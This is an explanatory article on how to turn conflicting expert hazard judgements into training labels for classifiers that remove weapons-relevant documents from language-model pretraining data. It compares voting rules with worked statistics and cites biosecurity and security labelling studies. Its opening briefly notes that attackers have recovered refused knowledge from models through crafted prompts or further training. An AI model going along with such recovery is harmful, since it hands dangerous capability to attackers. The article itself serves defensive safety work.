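# How to Combine Conflicting Expert Hazard Labels When Training Document Classifiers

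## The labelling problem and the four rules

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses hundreds of billions of words or more, much of it from the web. A small part of that text could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Later safety training can make a model refuse questions about this material, but the knowledge remains, and attackers have often recovered it with crafted prompts or a little extra training. Some developers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous documents before pretraining. Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so they use a hazard filter, which consists of a classifier and a threshold that together determine which documents are removed.

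The classifier learns to recognise hazardous documents from examples that experts have labelled. Experts often disagree about which documents are hazardous (the next section covers how often and by how much), so someone must choose a rule for turning their conflicting judgements into training data.

### From expert flags to a filtered corpus

Experts first read a sample of documents, and each expert flags the ones they consider hazardous. A rule then converts the flags on each document into a training label. A hard label is either 0 (harmless) or 1 (hazardous), while a soft label can lie anywhere in between. Engineers train the classifier to give each document a score from 0 to 1 that is close to its label. The trained classifier then scores every document in the corpus. The developer removes the documents that score above the threshold and trains the language model on the rest.

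*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports work at the AI company Anthropic, describes the scoring and removal steps this way. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first run a check that takes less compute, and send only documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms to the classifier.

A poor labelling rule can do a lot of damage because each expert label can affect how many documents are classified. The second project's classifier learned from 198,184 documents, of which about 74,000 had labels that traced back to subject experts. The others were machine-written variants or had labels from a language model. The main pretraining corpus held about 410 million documents, or about 5,500 for every expert-labelled one.

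### One paper, five experts

In an invented example, five experts read a virology methods paper that explains how to rebuild a virus from copies of its genome, so that vaccine researchers can test the effect of single mutations. Two experts flag the paper because the method would work equally well on a far more dangerous virus. The other three see a routine technique that any virology laboratory already knows. Papers like this are close to what biosecurity specialists call dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The paper is a contested document, meaning that some of its experts flag it and others do not. Its vote share, the fraction of its readers who flagged it, is 0.4.

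Under *majority vote*, a document counts as hazardous if more than half of its experts flag it. A paper flagged by two of five experts therefore gets the label 0, the same label as a paper on bird migration that nobody flagged.

The *any-flag rule* counts a document as hazardous if at least one expert flags it. The paper gets a 1, as it would have with a single flag.

*Adjudication* resolves disagreements among the original five experts by bringing in another expert or having the five discuss the document. The label is again 0 or 1, but it depends on who adjudicates and what instructions they follow, as well as on the votes.

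The last rule preserves the experts' disagreement by giving the paper a *soft label*, usually the vote share, which is 0.4 here. Training then pulls the classifier's score for similar papers towards 0.4.

Some dataset builders follow a fifth practice and discard contested documents. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found 29 papers that filtered their data by annotator agreement, about one in ten of those with human annotators. But a hazard filter must keep or remove every document in the corpus, which will contain thousands like the virology paper. If the classifier was trained only on clear cases, its decisions on those documents will be guesses.

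These choices reflect a disagreement about what the experts' votes represent. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat combining labels as a voting problem and distinguish two views of it. On the first, there is a true answer that each annotator detects imperfectly, so the best voting rule depends on what kinds of mistakes annotators make. On the second, annotators can legitimately disagree, and a single label discards that disagreement. Hazard labels seem to involve both. Whether a protocol would work on another virus is a question of fact, while how much risk makes a paper "hazardous" is partly a judgement about what to tolerate.

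### Which rule people use

Studies of language data tend to resolve disagreement by majority vote when they report a method, but most don't report one. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main computational-linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. They recorded no method of resolving disagreement for 2,030 of the tasks (76%). The share was 77% in the first four years and 76% in the last four.

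Of the 637 tasks with a stated method, 336 used majority vote. Another 219 used adjudication, by discussion until the annotators agreed (128), by a designated expert (56) or by a third annotator (35). Only 14 kept soft labels. Five weighted the votes by the annotators' reliability or expertise, and 63 used some other method or a mixture. The coding scheme had no category for the any-flag rule, so any tasks that used it are probably among those 63.

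The 76% includes tasks in which only one person labelled each item and tasks in which the researchers averaged the ratings, so in many cases there was no conflict to settle. Many of the tasks were used to evaluate a model's output and produced no training data. The extraction is also imperfect. For this field, the language model matched the human reference answers 79.7% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (78.9%).

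Klie and his co-authors looked at a narrower group, dataset papers where adjudication applied. Of these, 46% reported the method unclearly or not at all, so a reader cannot find out which rule made the labels. Another 34% used majority vote, and 14% had someone settle the labels by hand. These figures are probably the better guide to the kind of dataset a filter needs.

### Counting the errors

Comparing the rules requires a few standard measures, illustrated here with a made-up sample of 1,000 documents, of which 20 are hazardous. The *base rate* is the fraction of all documents that are hazardous, here 2%. The *threshold* is the score above which the filter removes a document. *Recall* is the fraction of hazardous documents that the filter removes. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of harmless documents that it removes, and *precision* is the fraction of removed documents that are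 hazardous. The table shows one classifier at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 50 | 120 |
| Hazardous documents among them | 16 | 19 |
| Recall | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| False-positive rate | 34 of 980 (3.5%) | 101 of 980 (10.3%) |
| Precision | 16 of 50 (32%) | 19 of 120 (16%) |

Lowering the threshold removes three more hazardous documents and 67 more harmless ones. Even at the higher threshold, where the false-positive rate is only 3.5%, two thirds of the documents the filter removes are harmless, because hazardous documents are so rare that a small fraction of the harmless ones can outnumber them. *Benign removal* means this loss of harmless documents, especially ordinary science.

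Precision also depends heavily on the documents in the test. O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of terms mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and measured a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. They then added mostly harmless web documents that contained terms from the list. With the same list, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

A classifier is well *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 documents that score about 0.2, about 20 should have the property in question. If only 5 do, the scores are too high. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to read a threshold as a level of risk. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, while O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105. The same score may not mean the same thing on both classifiers, so we can't tell from these thresholds alone which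 team was more cautious.

A classifier trained on soft labels (vote shares) may be perfectly calibrated to the chance that an expert would flag a document, but this can differ from the chance that the document is hazardous. If all the experts tend to miss the same kind of hazard, the chance of a flag can be near zero even when the chance of a hazard is not.

All the counts in the table depend on knowing which 20 documents are hazardous, but nobody knows whether the virology paper is one of them. If "hazardous" means "most experts would flag it", then the any-flag rule has produced a false positive. If the two experts who flagged the paper noticed a real danger that the other three overlooked, then majority vote has produced a miss. The five votes fit either reading, so a fair comparison of the rules needs a reference that does not come from those votes.

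### Errors in the labels and errors of the classifier

Suppose the virology paper really is hazardous. Majority vote labels it 0, so the classifier learns to score such papers near 0, and the paper stays in the corpus. The classifier has learned correctly from a wrong label. If the any-flag rule had correctly labelled the paper 1, but the classifier had seen few similar papers and scored it 0.1, the paper would still have stayed in the corpus, this time because of the classifier's error.

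The difference matters because the usual test finds only the second kind of error. Engineers hold back some labelled documents and check the classifier's scores against them. If those labels came from the same rule as the training labels, the classifier is scored as correct when it repeats the rule's mistakes.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best classifier of single tokens (words or pieces of words) disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. An automatic procedure had produced those labels, and Rathi and Radford describe them as systematically noisy, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels.

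To test whether a good classifier can compensate for bad labels, Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and then trained a much larger one on its labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one on single tokens but consistently less accurate on whole documents. The bad labels came from a weak model rather than from disagreement between experts, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a document classifier will correct for a poor labelling rule by itself.

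### Why a miss and a false alarm cost different things

A missed document may teach the model something dangerous, and the mistake is hard to undo. Rathi and Radford review studies in which researchers tried to remove knowledge from finished models, but a few steps of further training brought it back. They also tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping a growing share of their classifier's decisions, filtering the data accordingly, and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filtering much less effective. This suggests that even a classifier's last few errors do substantial harm, although random flips only crudely imitate expert disagreement, which presumably clusters on borderline documents.

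Removing benign documents makes the model worse at ordinary science. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology questions, the subjects closest to the material they wanted to remove. Rathi and Radford saw biology performance drop slightly when they filtered out medical content. A model that is weaker in biology is less useful to students and researchers, who greatly outnumber would-be attackers.

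O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered to keep misses low. Rathi and Radford offer an argument for this approach, which is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but leaves some of the neighbouring harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subject from what remains. Their results only partly support this, since the more aggressive filters also lowered performance across the board. However, a model that can learn biology from a few surviving documents might also learn something dangerous from the few harmful ones the filter misses, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this could happen with larger models than theirs.

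A developer who worries more about missing hazardous documents than about removing benign ones can either use the any-flag rule or keep majority-vote labels and lower the classifier's threshold. These options remove different documents. The any-flag rule adds positive examples that at least one expert flagged, which trains the classifier to find similar documents. A lower threshold removes the documents the classifier scores next highest, and if majority vote has labelled every paper like the virology paper 0, those papers may rank much lower.

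## How much specialists disagree about hazard

The choice of labelling rule matters only for documents that experts label differently. If experts disagreed about one document in ten thousand, a developer could pick any rule and get nearly the same filter. The closest evidence on how often they disagree comes from studies in which biologists and security researchers judged research projects, manuscripts, hacking tasks and language models' answers.

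### Biosecurity reviewers

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced DURC reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students to assess four real projects. The projects came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team used insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria. Another altered a fungus to evade the immune system of cockroaches. A third wanted cells to build proteins from amino acids outside the standard set, and the fourth engineered bacteria to produce the psychedelic drug psilocybin.

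Each participant read four to eight pages about a project, worked through questions adapted from the US government's guide to assessing DURC, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale.

Greene and colleagues expected the experts to vary less than the students, because experts share a body of knowledge. They found no sign of this, although with so few experts the test could have missed a modest difference. They also asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research has the potential to be DURC. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and varied more than the students' answers.

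The participants then chose which of eight measures they would use to manage each project's risk, from extra training to stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on 60% of these choices. Experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight measures on average, and two people endorsing measures at random at that rate would agree on about 58%. Agreement was higher (81%) on modifying or stopping a project, but mostly because few experts wanted to do either. On the six milder measures, it was 53%.

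The most useful result for labelling is that a small panel can miss an objection held by a minority of experts. Two of eight experts (25%) would have stopped the insect project. US policy requires review panels of at least five people, so Greene and colleagues asked how often a panel would include nobody who shared that view. If a quarter of all experts would stop the project, the chance that five randomly chosen members would all let it continue is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51.3%.

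The same arithmetic applies to a document-labeling team. With three readers per document, a concern held by a quarter of experts would go unrepresented 42% of the time, and the any-flag rule would then miss it. These percentages are imprecise because eight people are a small sample. A 95% confidence interval around two in eight runs from about 3% to 65%, and over that range the chance of a five-person panel with no objector falls from 85% to under 1%.

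Several features of the study suggest that it overstates everyday disagreement. Greene and colleagues picked projects that had raised concern before, and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work, so the sample had no clearly safe or clearly dangerous cases. The reviewers worked alone, whereas real panels discuss cases (a later section covers whether discussion improves judgements). They also couldn't question the project teams, and several complained that they lacked information. On the other hand, the analysis probably hid some disagreement by collapsing four possible answers about each measure into "endorsed" and "not endorsed".

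The reviewers were also judging projects rather than documents. A project reviewer can ask what safeguards a laboratory has, while someone labelling training data has to judge what a stranger could learn from the text. Most of a pretraining corpus is text that no biologist will flag, such as recipes and football reports, so disagreement on this scale is plausible only for the small part that resembles these projects.

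### A vote on two manuscripts

In one well-known case that did involve documents, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts about H5N1 bird flu in March 2012. Both reported mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously recommended publishing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's manuscript in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Ron Fouchier's after some revisions. If we treat a vote against publication as a flag, Fouchier's manuscript has a vote share of 0.33, so majority vote would label it harmless and the any-flag rule would label it hazardous.

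The 18 voting members disagreed about what the data showed, even though they had read the same pages, questioned the authors and heard from influenza and security specialists. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

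The vote is an imperfect measure of perceived hazard, because members were also weighing the benefits of publication. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* adds that officials had effectively ruled out a redacted version, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Some may have voted to publish a paper that they considered hazardous. The board concluded that both manuscripts still raised dual-use concerns. If the members had been asked to flag "dual-use research of concern", nearly all of them might have flagged each paper.

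### Measuring agreement when hazards are rare

Percentages like the 60% above are hard to interpret, because people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is how often two judgements of the same document conflict. Expected disagreement is how often two judgements would conflict if someone paired them at random, regardless of document. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse. On a scale with several levels, the ordinal version of alpha counts large gaps as worse than small ones. Krippendorff recommends a value of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones, as Sharma, Singh and colleagues note in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026).

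The table shows three invented cases in which two experts each read the same 100 documents.

| | Each flags 50, 45 in common | Each flags 10, 5 in common | Each flags 2, 1 in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

In the middle column, the experts disagree on 10 of 100 documents. Of their 200 judgements, 20 are flags, and pairing the judgements at random would produce a disagreement 18.1% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45. In the right-hand column, the experts agree on 98% of documents, but when one expert flags a document, the other flags it only half the time.

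Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance differently from alpha. It assumes that little agreement is accidental when one answer dominates, so the two measures can lead to very different conclusions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged the criticisms in peer reviews, reports both AC1 and Cohen's kappa (a relative of alpha for two annotators) because the answers were so lopsided. The two values differed substantially. For hazard labels, a high AC1 can reflect little more than agreement about the harmless documents. Alpha better indicates whether the experts agree about the hazardous ones.

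### Security researchers

Computer security has a similar dual-use problem, since demonstrating that a software flaw exists helps both the people who fix it and the people who exploit it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) collects 430 tasks that each call for such a demonstration. Three security researchers, with more than five years of practical experience on average, scored how close each demonstration would bring someone to a real attack, from 1 (major new research still needed) to 4 (trivial changes needed at most).

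Pairs of annotators gave the same score 52.5% of the time and came within one level 86.8% of the time. Alpha was 0.615, below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. These annotators had detailed written guidance with worked examples. They could also look at a language model's score and reasoning before giving their own, which may have made their scores more similar.

A hazard filter needs a yes or a no, so the more relevant figure is how often annotators agree when the scale is split in the middle. Pairs of annotators agreed 82.4% of the time and disagreed 17.6% of the time. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so this implies that about 26% of the tasks were contested. That share is high, but every task started from a real or purpose-built vulnerability, and a random sample of web pages about computing would surely produce less disagreement.

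Saebo and colleagues combined the three annotators' scores by majority vote, or by a rounded average if all three differed. To test the combined scores against something other than the annotators' opinions, they gave AI agents working demonstrations and measured how often the agents could turn them into attacks. For tasks with a combined score of 4, having the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27. For tasks with a score of 3, successes rose from 14 of 24 to 17 of 24. Three people who often disagree can therefore still produce a combined score that tracks real danger. The experiment didn't compare majority vote with other rules, but such a comparison would need this kind of outside reference.

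### Narrower questions and slower labels

Experts agree more when the question is more specific. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three PhD candidates with matching expertise judged each of 173 answers that language models had given to dangerous scientific questions. Alpha was 0.568 when they rated overall harmfulness from 1 to 5. It was 0.811 when they rated whether someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.768 when they rated how much the answer added to what is easy to find in public.

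Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to experts weighting these two considerations differently without saying so. One expert may worry most about a workable recipe for something mildly harmful, and another about an incomplete recipe for something catastrophic. This is plausible, but the narrower scales also came with a full description of every level, while the levels of the overall scale had only names such as "minor harm" and "high harm". Better definitions might have raised agreement on overall harm.

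*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Two annotators sorted 250 model responses to risky biomedical requests into four levels, from refusal to a complete workflow, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 before resolving their differences. They mostly checked for visible content, such as quantities, materials and ordered steps, and were not asked whether the information was dangerous or correct. A developer could similarly have experts record what a document contains, but would then have to decide which contents make it hazardous. This would move some of the disagreement from the annotators to whoever writes the policy.

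Careful labelling also takes a long time. Each SciHazard item took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate and 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review, or about 2.7 hours in all. At that rate, labelling the roughly 74,000 expert-labelled documents behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take about 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years. Simply flagging a document would be much quicker, because the SciHazard annotators also had to check facts and write out how an attacker might use each answer. But someone working quickly will presumably make more mistakes and miss more of the details that only a specialist would catch.

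### When a language model does the reading

Experts are expensive, which is one reason to have language models do the labelling. Sharma, Singh and their co-authors tried this on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched 52,713 papers for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens, and took the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 matches. GPT-4.1 read each title and abstract three times and scored it from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, grouped into DURC, pathogens with pandemic potential and the disclosure of sensitive technical detail.

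The model's average score reached 3 on at least one criterion for 232 of the 1,000 papers, but only 13 papers reached that level in all three groups. The criteria measure different things, so a paper can meet one and fail another without any disagreement. The difference between 232 and 13 is therefore not comparable to the difference between an any-flag rule and a unanimous vote, although it looks similar.

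Alpha between the repeated runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across criteria, and was lowest for whether an abstract revealed ways to make or acquire a dangerous agent. These figures measure how consistent one model is with itself. They do not measure how much experts agree with each other or with the model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation.

They also ran gpt-oss-120b, which was roughly as consistent between runs as GPT-4.1, but its average score on the keyword-matched papers was 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1. Two models, like two experts, can each be fairly consistent and still apply very different standards.

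### Four causes of disagreement

The virology paper from the previous section could have received flags from two of five experts for quite different reasons. These reasons matter because a rule that handles one well can handle another badly.

*Slips* are mistakes that the reader would correct on a second look. An expert might be tired, skip the methods section or click the wrong button. If slips are rare and independent, a majority of five will usually outvote them. The any-flag rule guards against an expert who overlooks a hazard, but it also turns every mistaken flag into a hazardous label. Showing people the same item again measures slips directly. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a study in which people who rate software vulnerabilities repeated ratings they had made nine months earlier. The idea came from an evaluator who scored one vulnerability twice,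 with no new information, and got two different results.

*Different thresholds* arise when experts see the same risk but tolerate different amounts of it. All five readers might agree that the virology paper would save a skilled attacker a few weeks, while only two think that is enough reason to remove it. In the iGEM study, people who rated a project as riskier asked for more safety measures, but the correlation was 0.49, so the risk ratings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how many measures people wanted. Differences in tolerance probably explain some of the rest. Majority vote applies the middle reader's tolerance, while the any-flag rule applies the most cautious reader's and so becomes stricter as the panel grows. Soft labels record how tolerance varies across the panel and leave the decision to whoever sets the filter's threshold.

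*Specialist knowledge* can make a lone flag the most valuable one. Perhaps one of the two experts has worked with the more dangerous virus and knows that the method transfers to it. Majority vote discards that knowledge. A specialist may also know that a frightening protocol fails without a step the paper omits, in which case the any-flag rule gives the document the less informed readers' label. On average, the experts in the iGEM study rated the projects as less risky than the students did (2.32 against 2.93). Greene and colleagues suggest this may be because experts have more often seen promising projects fail. Adjudication is the natural remedy for such disagreements because one expert can explain a fact to another.

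*Different ideas of what counts as hazard* can divide experts even when they have the same knowledge and tolerance for risk. Students rated the psilocybin project's risk at 3.50 on average and experts rated it at 1.80, possibly because the groups disagreed about whether making illegal drugs is a dual-use problem at all. For the virology paper, one expert might count anything that helps a trained laboratory, while another might count only what would help a beginner. Every rule for combining their labels then combines answers to different questions. A soft label of 0.4 would look like uncertainty about the danger even though the disagreement came from an unclear instruction. In that case, it is better to rewrite the instruction and ask the experts again.

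Any of these causes can produce two flags out of five, so a labelling team can't tell them apart from the votes alone. The team could learn more by showing experts some documents twice, comparing how often each expert flags the same set, and recording each expert's specialism. Greene and colleagues recommend that review forms also require experts to name a specific harm and explain how it would happen. An adjudicator can then check a specific claim, such as that the method works on a more dangerous virus, instead of having only a flag.

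## What each rule does to the labels, by calculation

If every document were either hazardous or harmless, and experts made mistakes at known rates, we could calculate the error rate of each labelling rule. No real panel meets these assumptions exactly, but changing them one at a time shows which rules depend on each.

This calculation assumes a sample of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, a base rate of 1%. Five experts read every document, each with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Their errors are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake on a document doesn't make another expert more likely to mislabel it.

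### At least k flags out of n

Majority vote and the any-flag rule both label a document hazardous if at least k of its n experts flag it. The threshold k is 1 for the any-flag rule and 3 for majority vote among five experts.

Suppose each expert flags a document with probability p. The chance that j particular experts flag it and the other n − j do not is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) ways to choose those j experts (ten ways to choose three from five, for instance). Adding up the outcomes with at least k flags gives the binomial formula:

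P(at least k flags) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

With p = 0.80 the formula gives the rule's recall, and with p = 0.05 its false-positive rate. Majority vote has a recall of 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 0.942. The any-flag rule labels a document hazardous unless all five experts leave it unflagged. The probability of that is 0.2⁵ for a hazardous document, about once in 3,000, and 0.95⁵ for a harmless one, or 77%, so the other 23% of harmless documents get a hazardous label.

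| Flags required | Hazardous documents caught, of 1,000 | Harmless documents labelled hazardous, of 99,000 | Hazardous labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag) | nearly 1,000 | 22,396 | 4% |
| 2 | 993 | 2,237 | 31% |
| 3 (majority) | 942 | 115 | 89% |
| 4 | 737 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 328 | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% |

A single expert would catch 800 hazardous documents and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless ones. Majority vote would catch more hazardous documents and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. The any-flag rule would catch more hazardous documents than either, but would also wrongly flag far more harmless ones.

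Requiring two flags catches 51 more hazardous documents than majority vote and mislabels 2,122 more harmless ones, or about 41 for each extra catch. Requiring only one flag catches just six more hazardous documents than requiring two, and mislabels about 3,150 more harmless ones for each extra catch. A developer who thinks missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as mislabelling a harmless document should therefore require two flags.

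Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove more generally that the best threshold becomes stricter as wrongly accepting a bad item becomes more harmful relative to rejecting a good one, or as bad items become more common. They tested this on 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast in four screening tasks, such as checking whether a program was correct. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each error is reduced the average loss by 13% compared with majority vote, even when the calculation assumed independent errors.

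The next table shows how quickly the any-flag rule becomes stricter as the panel grows, assuming every reader has the same error rates as before.

| Readers | Any-flag recall | Any-flag false-positive rate | Majority recall | Majority false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 14% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 23% | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 40% | 96.7% | under 0.001% |

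With ten readers, the any-flag rule mislabels eight times as many harmless documents as a single reader would. For a panel of five to keep the rule's false-positive rate at 5%, each reader would need a false-positive rate of about 1%. Uneven panels make the problem worse, because if a team sends its difficult documents to extra readers, whether a document is labeled hazardous depends partly on how many people read it.

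### Adjudication as a third vote

Now suppose two experts read each document and an adjudicator decides when they disagree. The adjudicator is as able as they are, errs independently and does not know how they voted. Every document then gets the same label as it would from a majority vote of three, because two experts who agree already form a majority and the third vote matters only when they disagree. Recall is 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.896, and the false-positive rate is 0.7%.

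The arrangement saves work because the adjudicator reads only the 9,725 documents on which the first two readers disagree (320 hazardous and 9,405 harmless), instead of all 100,000. But it produces better labels than a three-person vote only if the adjudicator has more skill, time or information, such as the first readers' written reasons.

Even a perfect adjudicator cannot correct mistakes on which the first readers agree. With two readers, the procedure would catch 960 hazardous documents and miss the other 40, which both readers would label harmless. It would also mislabel 248 harmless documents that both readers would label hazardous. With a panel of five, sending every contested document to a perfect adjudicator would remove nearly all the errors, but the adjudicator would have to read about 23,000 documents.

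Discussion works differently, because the experts can change each other's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that sharing evidence usually improves individual judgements but makes them less independent. Discussion can also spread a misleading argument or give a confident but mistaken expert too much influence.

### Why a vote share is not the probability of hazard

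A document flagged by two of five experts has a vote share of 0.4, but in the example the probability that it is hazardous is only 2.4%.

The reason is that hazardous documents are rare. The odds that the document is hazardous are 1 to 99 before anyone reads it. An expert is 16 times as likely to flag a hazardous document as a harmless one (a probability of 0.80 versus 0.05), so each flag multiplies the odds by 16. Each non-flag multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Two flags and three non-flags give odds of 1/99 × 16² × 0.21³, or about 0.024.

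| Flags out of five | Vote share | Probability of hazard at a 1% base rate | At a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The last column matters because a labelling team will rarely draw its sample at random. If it searches for suspicious documents first, far more than 1% of the sample may be hazardous. The same vote share then implies a higher probability that a document is hazardous in the sample than in the corpus.

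Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, point out that treating each expert's vote as a separate training example amounts to using the vote share as the probability of the true label. The vote share is not the correct probability in this example, but it still puts the documents in the right order, since more flags always mean a higher probability. Someone who knew the experts' error rates and the base rate could use the vote share to calculate the correct probability, but hard labels discard the vote share.

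Experts who know the rule might also vote differently. The Encyclopedia describes a juror who considers only the cases where their vote would change the verdict. Under the any-flag rule, a flag changes the label only if the other four experts see no hazard, and in that case the document is almost certainly harmless. An expert who followed this logic would never flag anything. According to the Encyclopedia, probably few people vote this way, because most care about giving their honest opinion. Still, a team could ask experts to judge the document without telling them how it will combine their flags.

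### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that there are two possible answers, that every voter picks one, and that the voters are equally able, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of each other (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches 1.

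The second part follows from the law of large numbers. If each expert is right with probability 0.8, the share of correct votes in a very large group will be close to 0.8, which is more than half.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority vote produces the fewest errors, but the proof needs an assumption that the theorem does not make, that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Hazardous documents are much rarer than harmless ones. If experts were right 80% of the time on both kinds, and 1% of documents were hazardous, a document flagged by four of five experts would have only a 39% probability of being hazardous. Minimising errors would then mean labelling a document hazardous only when all five experts flagged it. Majority vote does produce the fewest errors in the main example, but only because the experts there seldom flag harmless documents.

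Because hazards are rare, experts can be usually right and still miss most hazards. An expert who catches 30% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones is right about 98.3% of the sample, but nearly all the correct labels are on harmless documents. A majority of five such experts would catch 16% of the hazards, and a larger panel would catch even fewer. Adding experts helps majority vote find hazards only if the experts catch more than half of them.

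### One specialist among five

Some hazards are likely to fail that test because only a specialist can recognise them. Suppose one expert spots such a hazard with probability 0.9 and the other four each spot it with probability 0.1. The any-flag rule misses the hazard only if all five experts miss it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, so the rule's recall is 93%.

Majority vote catches a hazard only if at least two of the other four flag it along with the specialist, or at least three flag it when the specialist misses it. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.0523 + 0.1 × 0.0037, or about 5%. Requiring only two flags would catch 31%.

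These failures would be easy to overlook in an average. If 100 of the 1,000 hazardous documents were of this kind, and the rest were like those in the main example, majority vote would still catch 853. But 95 of the 147 it missed would be in the specialist's subject, so the training data would label nearly all hazards of that kind as harmless.

An unusually cautious expert causes the opposite problem. Suppose one of the five flags 30% of harmless documents and the others still flag 5%. The any-flag rule then mislabels 43% of harmless documents, while majority vote mislabels 0.45%. The any-flag rule keeps every flag raised by only one expert, whether it comes from specialist knowledge or excessive caution.

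### When experts make the same mistakes

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Experts who never discuss a document may still have trained in the same field, and they all read the same text. If the text describes a dangerous step obscurely, several of them may miss it. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, report this pattern among annotators finding names in text, who tended to miss the same difficult names.

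In a simple model, all five experts share a single expert's verdict on a random 30% of documents and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between any two experts' votes is then 0.3 within the hazardous documents and within the harmless ones.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.3 | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag: hazardous documents missed | fewer than 1 | 60 | 200 |
| Any-flag: harmless documents mislabelled | 22,396 | 17,162 | 4,950 |
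| Majority: hazardous documents missed | 58 | 101 | 200 |
| Majority: harmless documents mislabelled | 115 | 1,565 | 4,950 |

The any-flag rule now misses 60 hazardous documents instead of almost none, and majority vote mislabels about 14 times as many harmless documents as before. When the experts always agree, every rule gives the same label as a single expert would.

Adding experts helps less when their judgments are correlated. A formula in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts n correlated experts into n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, five experts are equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts, ten are equivalent to 2.7, and no panel can exceed about 3.3.

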